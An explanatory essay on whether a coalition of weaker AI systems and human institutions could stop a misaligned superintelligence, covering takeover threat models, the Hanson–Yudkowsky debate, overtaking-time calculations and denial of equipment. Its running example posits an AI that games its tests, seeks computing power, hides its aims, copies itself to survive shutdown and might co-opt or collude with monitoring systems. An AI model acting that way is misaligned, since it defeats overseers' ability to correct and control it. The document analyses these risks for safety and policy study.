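# Whether a coalition of weaker systems could defeat a superintelligence

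## What the idea claims

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most people now use it to mean artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on how to keep such a system safe is about whether its makers can give it the right goals, or keep it confined, before it does harm. Some writers instead consider whether others could stop it if its makers failed. A superintelligence would probably appear in a world that already has many other capable AI systems, along with governments, companies and security teams, and these might be able to restrain, catch or defeat it.

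In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician and retired US Air Force colonel Sotos (2021) recounts Bostrom's doubts. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above beetles, and so might foresee and evade every defence they devised. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, leaves more room for resistance, because a dangerous system could fall anywhere in the wide range between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable". Whether a group of weaker systems has a chance depends a good deal on where in that range the dangerous system falls.

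### The terms

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Carlsmith uses a closely related notion, "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A thermostat doesn't do this, but AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, does, with a model that covers only the board. Carlsmith worries about agents with a much wider model, good enough to predict what would happen if they had more computing power or if somebody tried to switch them off.

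A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A system built to make money on the stock market that buys the wrong share because it misjudged the price is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it still has the right goal. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

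Some misaligned systems would do only local harm. For example, a misaligned controller of an electricity grid might cut off one town in certain storms, which could do serious harm there without threatening humanity's future. The danger grows when a misaligned system also seeks power. Carlsmith expects many misaligned agents to do this, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal.

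A coalition is several weaker AI systems acting against one stronger system, with or without people and states on their side. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the stronger system and its opponents.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs a superintelligence, S, to discover new medicines. S's makers grade its work with a set of tests, and training has left S with the goal of scoring well on them, whether or not the medicines work. S would score higher if it had more computing power and if nobody could change the tests, so it has a reason to pursue both and to hide that it is doing so.

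Twenty weaker systems operate around S. Six work inside the company, where they read S's output and records of its actions. The other fourteen work for banks, a firm that rents out computers, the operators of a power grid, commercial laboratories and government agencies that defend networks. Three developers trained the twenty between them. Each system is very good at its job, but S is better at nearly everything, usually including that job. The people who run the weaker systems give them instructions, read their warnings and can switch them off.

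The idea, applied here, is that the twenty systems and their operators can stop S although no one of them could do it alone.

### Two senses of "peripheral"

Sotos uses "central system" for the part that decides, whether a machine, a person or both. A "peripheral system" is anything the central system uses to affect the world, so the twenty weaker systems are not peripheral merely because they surround S. Weapons, laboratories and computer networks are peripheral systems. Words are too, since a pamphlet can help to start a revolution, as Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* did in America. Sotos's best example is Joseph Stalin, who was not superintelligent but controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and so could kill a million people in two years without a war, which he could not have done with the same brain in Switzerland.

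In this sense, S's peripheral systems are the laboratory robots it directs, the company network, any money it can spend, and the messages it writes to the staff.

Each sense of "periphery" suggests a strategy. If the periphery is the twenty other systems, the natural plan is to have them watch S, report it and if necessary fight it. If the periphery is the equipment, the plan is to deprive S of equipment it could use, as Sotos recommends. Both plans change the world S would have to act in, rather than S itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence in the act of doing harm would also stop one that faithfully obeyed a criminal or a rogue state, a case that better goals and better confinement at the source do not cover.

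Two hypothetical programs illustrate the difference between the strategies. Vermeer (2025) examined both for the policy research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. Neither program exists, and Vermeer calls them highly speculative, though relatively more likely to work than the other measures in the study.

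The two senses overlap when a system can change sides. The system that helps to run the power grid belongs to the coalition for as long as it follows its operators. If S breaks into it or persuades it to switch sides, it becomes part of S's equipment. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) describes a worldwide version of this, in which AI systems everywhere coordinate against humanity, including most of those that people were trying to use for help. Adding a twenty-first system to the coalition therefore adds both a defender and another system that S might capture.

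### What "defeat" can mean

Karnofsky's essay makes the reverse claim, that AI systems acting together could defeat all of humanity, and by "defeat" it means people "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". That standard is too strict for a coalition's victory over a superintelligence, because the coalition could win much earlier and with less effort.

Suppose S needs a second data centre, outside the company's control, before it can survive an attempt to switch it off. The coalition might keep S from gaining the means to do harm. The rental firm's system turns down the order for computers, the banks' systems block the payment, and S stays where it is. S is still misaligned and running, and possibly nobody has understood what the order was for.

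Or the coalition might catch S and switch it off. One of the six systems inside the company detects that the records do not match the work and sends a warning, a person reads and believes it, and the engineers cut the power. This works while S runs only on machines the engineers control.

In open conflict, the superintelligence already has copies elsewhere, along with money and perhaps human helpers. The coalition has to find and destroy every copy while the superintelligence fights back.

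Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A coalition could block every route to power for years and never catch S because, as Carlsmith notes, a misaligned system with long-term goals may behave well long after its release if an open attempt is not yet worth the risk. The coalition could also catch S and be unable to remove it. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could not destroy them all without shutting down the internet or wiping out existing computers. According to Vermeer, even shutting down the internet could, if everything went well, stop a rogue AI from spreading but would "contain, but not eradicate" it, and people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet.

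Open conflict can also do more harm than good. Vermeer considered nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. By a rough calculation, covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers, and the detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt the people who still had to fight it.

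### What has to be true for it to work

The coalition needs enough strength in total, members that stay on the same side, and action in time.

Carlsmith argues that whether an attempt to seize power succeeds depends on both the ability of the system making it and the opposition it meets. A machine that outperforms the best individual experts may not have outperformed the best organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI that does what they ask. That favours the coalition. But a superintelligence is software, so it can be copied, which favours the superintelligence. Karnofsky estimated, from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That number of copies equals 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the estimate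 does not assume that any of them is superintelligent.

Computing power is therefore a better measure of each side's strength than a count such as "twenty against one". Vermeer sees a possible advantage for the defenders here, because they could give a hunter AI entire data centres while the rogue had to break into machines to use them. The advantage would be much smaller if S still controlled the hardware its makers had given it. If S got far enough ahead to dominate all the others combined, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, adding members to the coalition would not help.

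A coalition's members may not stay on the same side, and their strength can then make the problem worse. A common objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will keep any one system in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance gives no protection if the AI systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. All twenty would then be on S's side. Karnofsky does not treat this as settled, and another Karnofsky essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, lists "AI checks and balances" among the reasons for hope. Under this approach, some systems would criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, though none might be safe alone. Eric Drexler, who has long advocated it, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that a group of systems can be trustworthy even when its individual members are not.

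The disagreement is largely about whether the AI systems would collude, meaning cooperate against the people who set them to check one another. A coalition can also fail without collusion. Three developers trained the twenty systems, so a trick that gets past one system may well get past six or seven. Engineers call this correlated failure, and it means the twenty systems provide less protection than twenty independent ones would.

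Even a brilliant plan may take time, because it may require things that do not exist yet, such as Sotos's example of radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world. People can still block the plan until S has what it needs. How long they have depends on how fast AI is improving, and Carlsmith warns that rapid improvement leaves less time to learn from smaller failures. Those failures may also become harder to see, since a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect.

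Finding out who the enemy is takes time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency", the players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second turn, about a week later in game time. RAND lists attributing the attack as a key need. Vermeer concludes that governments should agree on their response before a crisis, because they would have no time to start negotiating during one.

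These requirements conflict. If each of the twenty systems must ask a person before it acts, people keep control of the coalition, but it may respond too late. The coalition is faster if the systems can act without asking, but then the outcome depends entirely on whose side they are on.

### What the winners do with people

A coalition could meet all three conditions and people could still lose. Carlsmith fears the permanent disempowerment of practically all humans, which one AI or many could bring about. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it. If the twenty systems beat S and keep what they took from it, their operators will be in the same position as the chimpanzees.

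Vermeer finds the same difficulty with the hunter/killer AI, which must be strong enough to beat a rogue AI and must also stay under human control or share human aims. These requirements may be incompatible, because the restraints that keep the hunter obedient could also make it lose. People could conceivably share power with AI systems they cannot remove, but Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last. The coalition must be strong enough to defeat S and still be willing to hand control back, which is a lot to expect from systems that nobody fully trusts.

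### AI in December 2026

No publicly available system is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the strongest can work as agents on long tasks with little supervision. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Developers have already set thousands of agents to work on a single problem at once.

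## Whether one project can outgrow everyone else

A coalition can start out much stronger than a superintelligence and still lose if the superintelligence grows faster than everyone else combined. How likely this is depends on whether a single AI project, such as the company that runs S, could outgrow the rest of the world before anyone stopped it.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether one project could outgrow everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

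Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments would matter more. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI program would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of how this is supposed to happen. One AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find and apply a big innovation in the system's architecture.

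Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was a team led by the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart in the 1960s, which had a similar plan for improving computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

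Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools helped people think, but people still did the thinking. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, a group cannot outpace it with a 50 percent productivity gain that leads to further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent. The problem is worse for a group that makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, because a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the research that other people now do.

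Yudkowsky illustrated how unstable a race could then become by describing several teams trying to run copies of human researchers on very fast computers. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its researchers run at ten thousand times human speed, so they do about a year's work in the first hour and use it to make themselves ten times faster. In the next hour they do ten years' work. Yudkowsky did not expect events to go this way, and the example depends on computers far beyond those of 2008. But it shows how a one-day lead, which would be worthless in most industries, could become very large if nearly all the work of improvement happened inside one project.

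Hanson relied on history instead. Human economic growth has accelerated sharply about three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and the first movers' share of the gains has tended to shrink. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over territory and neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained a great deal from industry, but its regions needed one another and other countries could copy them. Hanson attributed the first movers' shrinking share mainly to information leaking more easily.

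Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on Hanson's list of factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the others. Leaks, common standards and dependence on other firms' products narrow the gap. It widens if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Most of their disagreement is about whether this feedback would widen the gap faster than leaks would narrow it.

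Hanson calculated that an AI that went from unimportant to world-beating in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, at a rate of one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right. He said it might take some years to reach a critical point, and then another two to six orders of magnitude to reach machines that build things atom by atom. A rise that took two years would still support the argument. If the two years covered that last stretch, capability would double every five to sixteen weeks, which is much easier to believe than every three hours and slow enough for other people to notice.

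The two debated again in person in 2011. According to Hanson's account, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Yudkowsky argued that AI projects resembled species because they used little of one another's work. This argument has held up poorly, since today's leading systems build on published methods and need data centres that no small team could afford, much as Hanson's picture of shared progress would suggest. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would do a growing share of AI research.

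Yudkowsky still expects a fast rise. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. One of its examples is Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. This is good evidence that AI need not pause at the human level, but weaker evidence that one project would leave the others behind, because several could pass through the human range together.

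### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the speed of AI's rise from human level to superintelligence largely determines whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate all the others combined. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. With a gap that size, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins if the rise takes days, but many projects will be going through it at once if it takes decades.

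Bostrom also listed six kinds of work in which a large lead would matter most: improving intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. In his terms, an agent has a "superpower" in one of these areas only if its abilities there "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time.

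Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superintelligence would certainly have supercapabilities, but it would have superpowers only if everyone else lacked comparable abilities, and people can influence whether they do.

Suppose S can find a flaw in a bank's software in an hour that would take a human team a year to find. If there were no other advanced AI, S could break into almost any bank's computers. But if the banks' own AI systems had spent the previous year finding and fixing such flaws, S would gain much less from the same ability.

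Drexler expects S to be in a world of this second kind. Many groups do AI research, and people can train and run any successful design many times for different purposes. A new system will therefore usually have peers, and Drexler thinks their combined ability will exceed its own. He regards the classic picture of an AI confined in a box, with only humans outside, as an idealisation, because most of the world's AI would be outside the box too.

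The distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers holds whatever happens, but the expectation that others will keep up is a forecast, and Drexler acknowledges how it could fail. If AI greatly speeds up AI research and one group keeps the best research tools to itself, wide gaps could open, leaving that group with the strongest capabilities. How far ahead the coalition starts would then matter less than how quickly the leading group is catching up with it.

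### How long overtaking takes

A simple model gives a feel for the times involved. Let the leader's strength be 1 at the start and let everyone else's add up to R. If both grow exponentially, at rates g_L for the leader and g_R for the rest, then after t years the leader's strength is e^(g_L × t) and the rest's is R × e^(g_R × t). Setting these equal gives the time at which the leader draws level with everyone else combined:

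t = ln(R) / (g_L − g_R)

"Strength" here has to mean something broad. Hanson suggested total capacity to do things, roughly like economic output.

Suppose the rest of the world is 20 times as strong as S's company and doubles its strength every year. To catch up, the company has to double about 4.3 more times than everyone else does. If it doubles every three months, it doubles four times a year while the rest of the world doubles once, so it gains three doublings a year and catches up in about 1.4 years. If it doubles every nine months, it gains only a third of a doubling a year and needs about 13 years.

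The table gives the overtaking time for other cases, with the rest always doubling once a year.

| Leader doubles every | Rest 20 times as strong | Rest 40 times as strong | Rest 1,000 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 5.3 years | 10 years |
| 9 months | 13 years | 16 years | 30 years |
| 12 months | never | never | never |

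The coalition's size has little effect on how long it stays ahead. If the leader doubles in strength every three months, increasing the coalition's strength from 20 times the leader's to 40 times delays the leader from overtaking it by only four months. Slowing the leader to a doubling every nine months delays this by more than eleven years. The coalition should therefore focus more on narrowing the difference in growth rates than on recruiting members.

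### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out copying, which may be its most important omission. Suppose the other projects copy whatever the leader had some months earlier instead of growing at their own rate. They then grow as fast as the leader, and its relative lead stops growing. If the leader doubles in strength every three months and the others are six months behind, each of them is a quarter as strong as the leader. Twenty such followers with similar equipment are together five times as strong as the leader, and remain so as long as the doubling rate and the lag stay the same.

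The leader would need a lead of 4.3 doublings, or about 13 months, to outweigh all twenty followers, but just under five months to outweigh three. The more well-equipped followers there are, the longer the lead must be before the leader outweighs them, even if the leader grows equally fast in each case.

Followers can copy the leader by reading published research, hiring its staff, studying its products or stealing its models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some analysts who believe espionage would make any state's advantage short-lived. But a thief who copies a model does not get the data centres needed to run it at the same scale. If the leader has most of the computing power, followers will not match it even if they copy its software perfectly.

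Trade also affects both growth rates. S's company has to buy chips and electricity, so suppliers could slow its growth by refusing to sell. When the company sells access to its AI, its customers grow faster, including those who might later have to oppose it. A company that keeps its best system for its own research gives up the income from selling access but widens the gap between its growth and everyone else's.

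The rest of the world can also act before the leader catches up. If catching up takes 13 years, governments have time to notice and agree on limits. But if it takes 17 months, a coalition that began 20 times as strong as the leader is only two and a half times as strong after one year. A government that waits for conclusive proof may have lost most of its advantage by the time the proof arrives.

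Early action has its own dangers, especially if the leader is a state. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth as a cause of war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two sides could each believe they would win. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that merely fears such an attempt might still be quick to attack in a crisis. States have often allied against a rising power, but a coalition that acts early against a country's AI might cause the disaster it was trying to prevent.

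The table shows when a project would draw level with everyone else, but Bostrom's definition of a superpower requires it to exceed them substantially, which would happen some time later. The project may also need time to turn a technical lead into control. Yudkowsky considered a group that built self-replicating machines a week before its rivals, and thought a week might be far too short because the group would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing.

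But the rest of the world rarely acts as one. If only a quarter of its strength opposes the leader, R falls from 20 to 5, and the time the leader needs falls from 17 months to about nine. The leader might need even less time if it can attack by surprise, or if attacking is much easier than defending.

Finally, growth rates change. An AI that improves its own research might keep speeding up, which is Yudkowsky's central argument, or it might slow down as the easy improvements run out. Hanson observed that an economy contains dozens of factors that speed one another up, yet together they usually produce steady exponential growth with rare jumps. The formula with constant rates fits Hanson's view fairly well, but if Yudkowsky is right, it overestimates how much time the coalition has.

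### Spreading AI so that nobody leads

If a very capable system can dominate only when others lack its capability, one policy is to make sure that others have it. This was partly why OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Its announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should be shared as broadly and evenly as possible. Two of the founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, so a world with many AIs should likewise be able to stop an occasional bad actor. Altman has kept to the general idea. In a podcast interview reported in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he argued against having a single superintelligence.

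Within days of OpenAI's launch, the writer Scott Alexander replied in the essay *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if everybody can use the latest designs, somebody will always skip the precautions, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace of development. Openness does prevent anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one to have AI. He thought this tradeoff was good if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but terrible if it improves suddenly and is hard to control.

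Suppose fifty groups can each build a superintelligence, and each has a 1 percent chance of building one that nobody can stop. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one group does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single group. This calculation supports Alexander only if the other 49 groups cannot in fact stop such a system. If they can, having more groups adds defenders as well as risks, so the underlying disagreement is about whether a coalition would work.

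Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued more specifically in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less. This is a reasonable argument about criminals, but it does not help much against S, which belongs to a company with a great deal of computing power. If everyone's defences run on copies of the same open model, they could also all fail in the same way.

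The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and that several competing companies are much safer than one laboratory. He adds that open models further improve the balance of power and give defenders better tools for protecting computer networks. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's.

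Naam expects no natural monopoly in AI because customers can switch between language models very easily, unlike users of a computer's operating system. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will capture the market. But a company that pulls ahead in research might not need customers, in which case their freedom to switch would not restrain it.

In *two ai futures to choose from* (2026), Naam places the burden of proof on people who think AI is too dangerous to spread. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments. He says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

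Naam deserves credit for naming a test, but the test is hard to apply. Under Drexler's distinction, nobody can tell whether a model threatens humanity by examining it alone, because that depends on what everyone else has. The evidence might also come too late, since a company cannot take back a model once it has released it for anyone to download. People recovered from the accidents that past technologies caused and learned from them. Naam's historical argument works if AI accidents are similar, but not if people cannot recover from the first serious one.

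In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) shares Naam's fear of concentrated power but favours pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Today the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, but superintelligence could change that. Dickens thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced, though not automatically. Even if power stayed balanced, the spread of AI would increase the risk of catastrophe from competition.

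In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) now argues for using a lead rather than giving it away. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, companies that take safety seriously should agree to stop for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasts, study systems on the brink of superintelligence during that time, and release one at the last moment before the rivals catch up. In the copying model above, a leader that doubles every three months and has a six-month lead is four times as strong as its nearest follower, and Alexander would use up that advantage to make the leader's system safe.

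Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback plan amounts to saying that the good side should build dangerous AI first. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, though he says he has only medium confidence in the whole argument. His description of the choice is accurate. Under Alexander's plan, the world is safe if a few companies are careful and get the leader's goals right. The weaker systems outside those companies contribute very little, and if the companies fail, nobody else has prepared to stop what they built.

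### Leads and research speed in 2026

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best public models. This is good news for people who want to spread AI widely. In the copying model, if a leader doubles in strength every three months, a follower three months behind with the same computing power is half as strong. A handful of such followers could together outweigh the leader.

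However, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, a November 2026 Axios article, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap between an open model and the strongest model in the world is therefore longer than published comparisons of public models suggest, and outsiders cannot measure it.

Axios also found that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One reason to do so is safety, since the internal models have been hard to control in tests, but Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It would also deny everyone else the tools to keep up, which is the situation Drexler described as leading to one dominant group.

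Whether one project's lead grows depends on how much its internal models speed up research, and the companies' reports on this conflict. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

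Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed one new model's unusually good result to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

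These reports conflict partly because they measure different things. A company's AI can write most of the code while research goes hardly any faster, if people still have to choose the experiments, check the results and wait for computing time. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but nobody has reported that AI itself is improving 45 times as fast. Yudkowsky made the same point about Engelbart, whose tools sped up only a small part of the work that led to better tools.

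Anthropic's 26 percent gives a rough idea of the effect on growth. Suppose Claude's share of the work took no time and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old pace. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If strength grew in proportion, a company that used to double every year would double about every nine months. It would take about 13 years to overtake a rest of the world that started 20 times as strong and kept doubling every year. This estimate could be too low, because AI also helps people with their share, or too high, because supervising Claude takes time. Anthropic also sells Claude to others, which speeds up the rest of the world.

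The company would have to do research four times as fast to double every three months instead. By the same calculation, AI would have to do 75 percent of the work instantly. That share is nearly three times Anthropic's figure for August, but the August figure was more than 26 times February's.

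## Denying a superintelligence the machinery it would act through

A project that has surpassed everyone else in ability still needs equipment to act on the world. Sotos therefore proposes that defenders, who may be unable to match a superintelligence's mind, limit the weapons, laboratories, networks and other peripheral systems it can reach. They can start before it exists.

### Why Sotos starts with the equipment

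A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world could not hurt anyone. Sotos compares it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost unable to move or speak. He concludes that the danger of any intelligence comes from its peripheral systems. Stalin, with the same brain, would have done far less harm in Switzerland. An asteroid could end civilisation with no intelligence.

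Sotos adds that people will usually gain access to the dangerous equipment before a superintelligence does. He calls software a "savant" if it far exceeds people in only one or a few fields, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic. A malicious person with savant software can already misuse many of the things a malicious superintelligence might misuse later. Protecting the equipment guards against both, so it is useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

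Sotos's model is the decades-long American effort to stop any unauthorised person from launching a nuclear weapon. The safeguards have flaws, but so far they have worked. The systems that supply food, water, energy and information have no comparable protection, although many of them connect to the internet. Sotos would like a new superintelligence with Stalin's ambitions to emerge in a world more like Switzerland than the Soviet Union, where it would have less machinery to act through.

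The argument shows that a superintelligence needs equipment, but not that its intelligence matters little once it has some. A better planner gets more out of the same laboratory, and may find a dangerous use for equipment that everyone else considers harmless. Some equipment is also impossible to take away. S's company could remove the laboratory robots and have its staff run every experiment by hand, but S would still have to tell the staff what it had discovered, and Sotos counts words as a peripheral system. A superintelligence that could not affect the world at all would be useless to its owners.

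In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold a more cautious version of the same view. They argue that an AI's capability is not enough to cause catastrophe, because the outcome also depends on what the system can reach, whether it can keep running, and whether the safeguards around it fail. Blocking one necessary step lowers the risk from that route, but defenders then have to check whether another route leads to the same outcome.

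### The time before a plan has its equipment

Sotos argues that a machine can become superintelligent without immediately becoming invulnerable. This is a reply to Bostrom's comparison of people to beetles, which suggests that a superintelligence would see through every defence. Suppose a machine needs only minutes to become superintelligent and devise a perfect plan, but the plan requires the DNA sequence of every living person. Intelligence alone could not provide those sequences that quickly. Until the machine has them, it is in what Sotos calls a "vulnerability window", when people can still stop the plan.

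He also points out that snakes bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand. This is good evidence that a much less intelligent creature can hurt a more intelligent one, but not that it can keep control, since people decide where snakes may live and have driven many animals to extinction without intending to.

How long the window lasts depends on the plan. Sotos chose examples that would take years of manufacturing or collecting, but a superintelligence would presumably prefer a plan that used equipment already on sale. If S wants a second data centre, it needs a contract, a payment and somebody to authorise them, which might take a few weeks. A plan that only involves breaking into computers might need no new equipment.

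Defenders can gain time by slowing the ordinary steps for acquiring machinery. For example, a firm could wait a week before renting a very large number of computers to a new customer. The delay would inconvenience honest customers, and it would help only if someone used the week to find out what the computers were for.

### How much danger one more actor adds

Sotos also tried to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the risk that people already pose. Suppose N people each have the ability to end civilisation, act independently, and have the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then (1 − P)^(N × y). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which Sotos calls the LD50, for "lethal duration":

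LD50 = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 such people, each with a probability of one in a million a year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of those people raises N to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly proportional to 1/N², because each newcomer removes a smaller fraction of an already shorter lifespan.

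This argument explains Sotos's title. The first superintelligence would be a great technical event, but it might matter no more to human survival than one additional dangerous biologist.

But people who worry about superintelligence think its chance of ending civilisation would be far higher than one in a million. Sotos allows for this by counting a more dangerous actor as several standard ones, so an actor with 100 times the usual probability counts as 100 people. He then considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year. He took the number from a 2008 survey in which researchers gave 5 percent odds that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people before 2100, and made it far more severe by applying it to every year.

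A 5 percent yearly chance is 50,000 times one in a million, so N goes from 3,000 to the equivalent of 53,000. On these numbers, the median falls from 231 years to about 13, so civilisation loses about 218 years to the superintelligence instead of 28 days. If the survey's 5 percent is spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, the median falls only to about 195 years. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous the superintelligence is, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

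Sotos gives two answers. First, he equates a superintelligence this dangerous with giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation, and he thinks such a spread of destructive ability is nearer and more likely than murderous software. Second, if people already have a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to the risk.

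Both answers hold only if N, or the danger from each person, is very large. The table applies the formula to three values of N and adds a superintelligence with a 5 percent yearly chance.

| People able to end civilisation | Median survival without the superintelligence | Median survival with it | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 218 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.7 years | 14 years |
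| 300,000 | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 4 months |

The superintelligence makes little difference only in the last row, where civilisation probably has less than three years left anyway. In the first row, people alone have about a 6 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, and the superintelligence raises it to about 66 percent.

The formula also treats the actors as independent. S might help some of the other 3,000, or teach the necessary skills to people who lacked them, in which case its arrival would increase N by much more than one.

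Still, the same formula supports Sotos's practical advice better than it supports his title. If society dealt with all 3,000 dangerous people but left the superintelligence alone, the median would rise by less than a year. If society instead made the equipment harder to misuse, so that every actor's yearly chance, including the superintelligence's, fell to a tenth of its current value, the median would rise from 13 years to about 131. Measures that a superintelligence cannot get around are therefore worth far more than measures that stop only people, and safeguards designed to stop people might not stop a superintelligence.

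### How an AI without a body could get equipment

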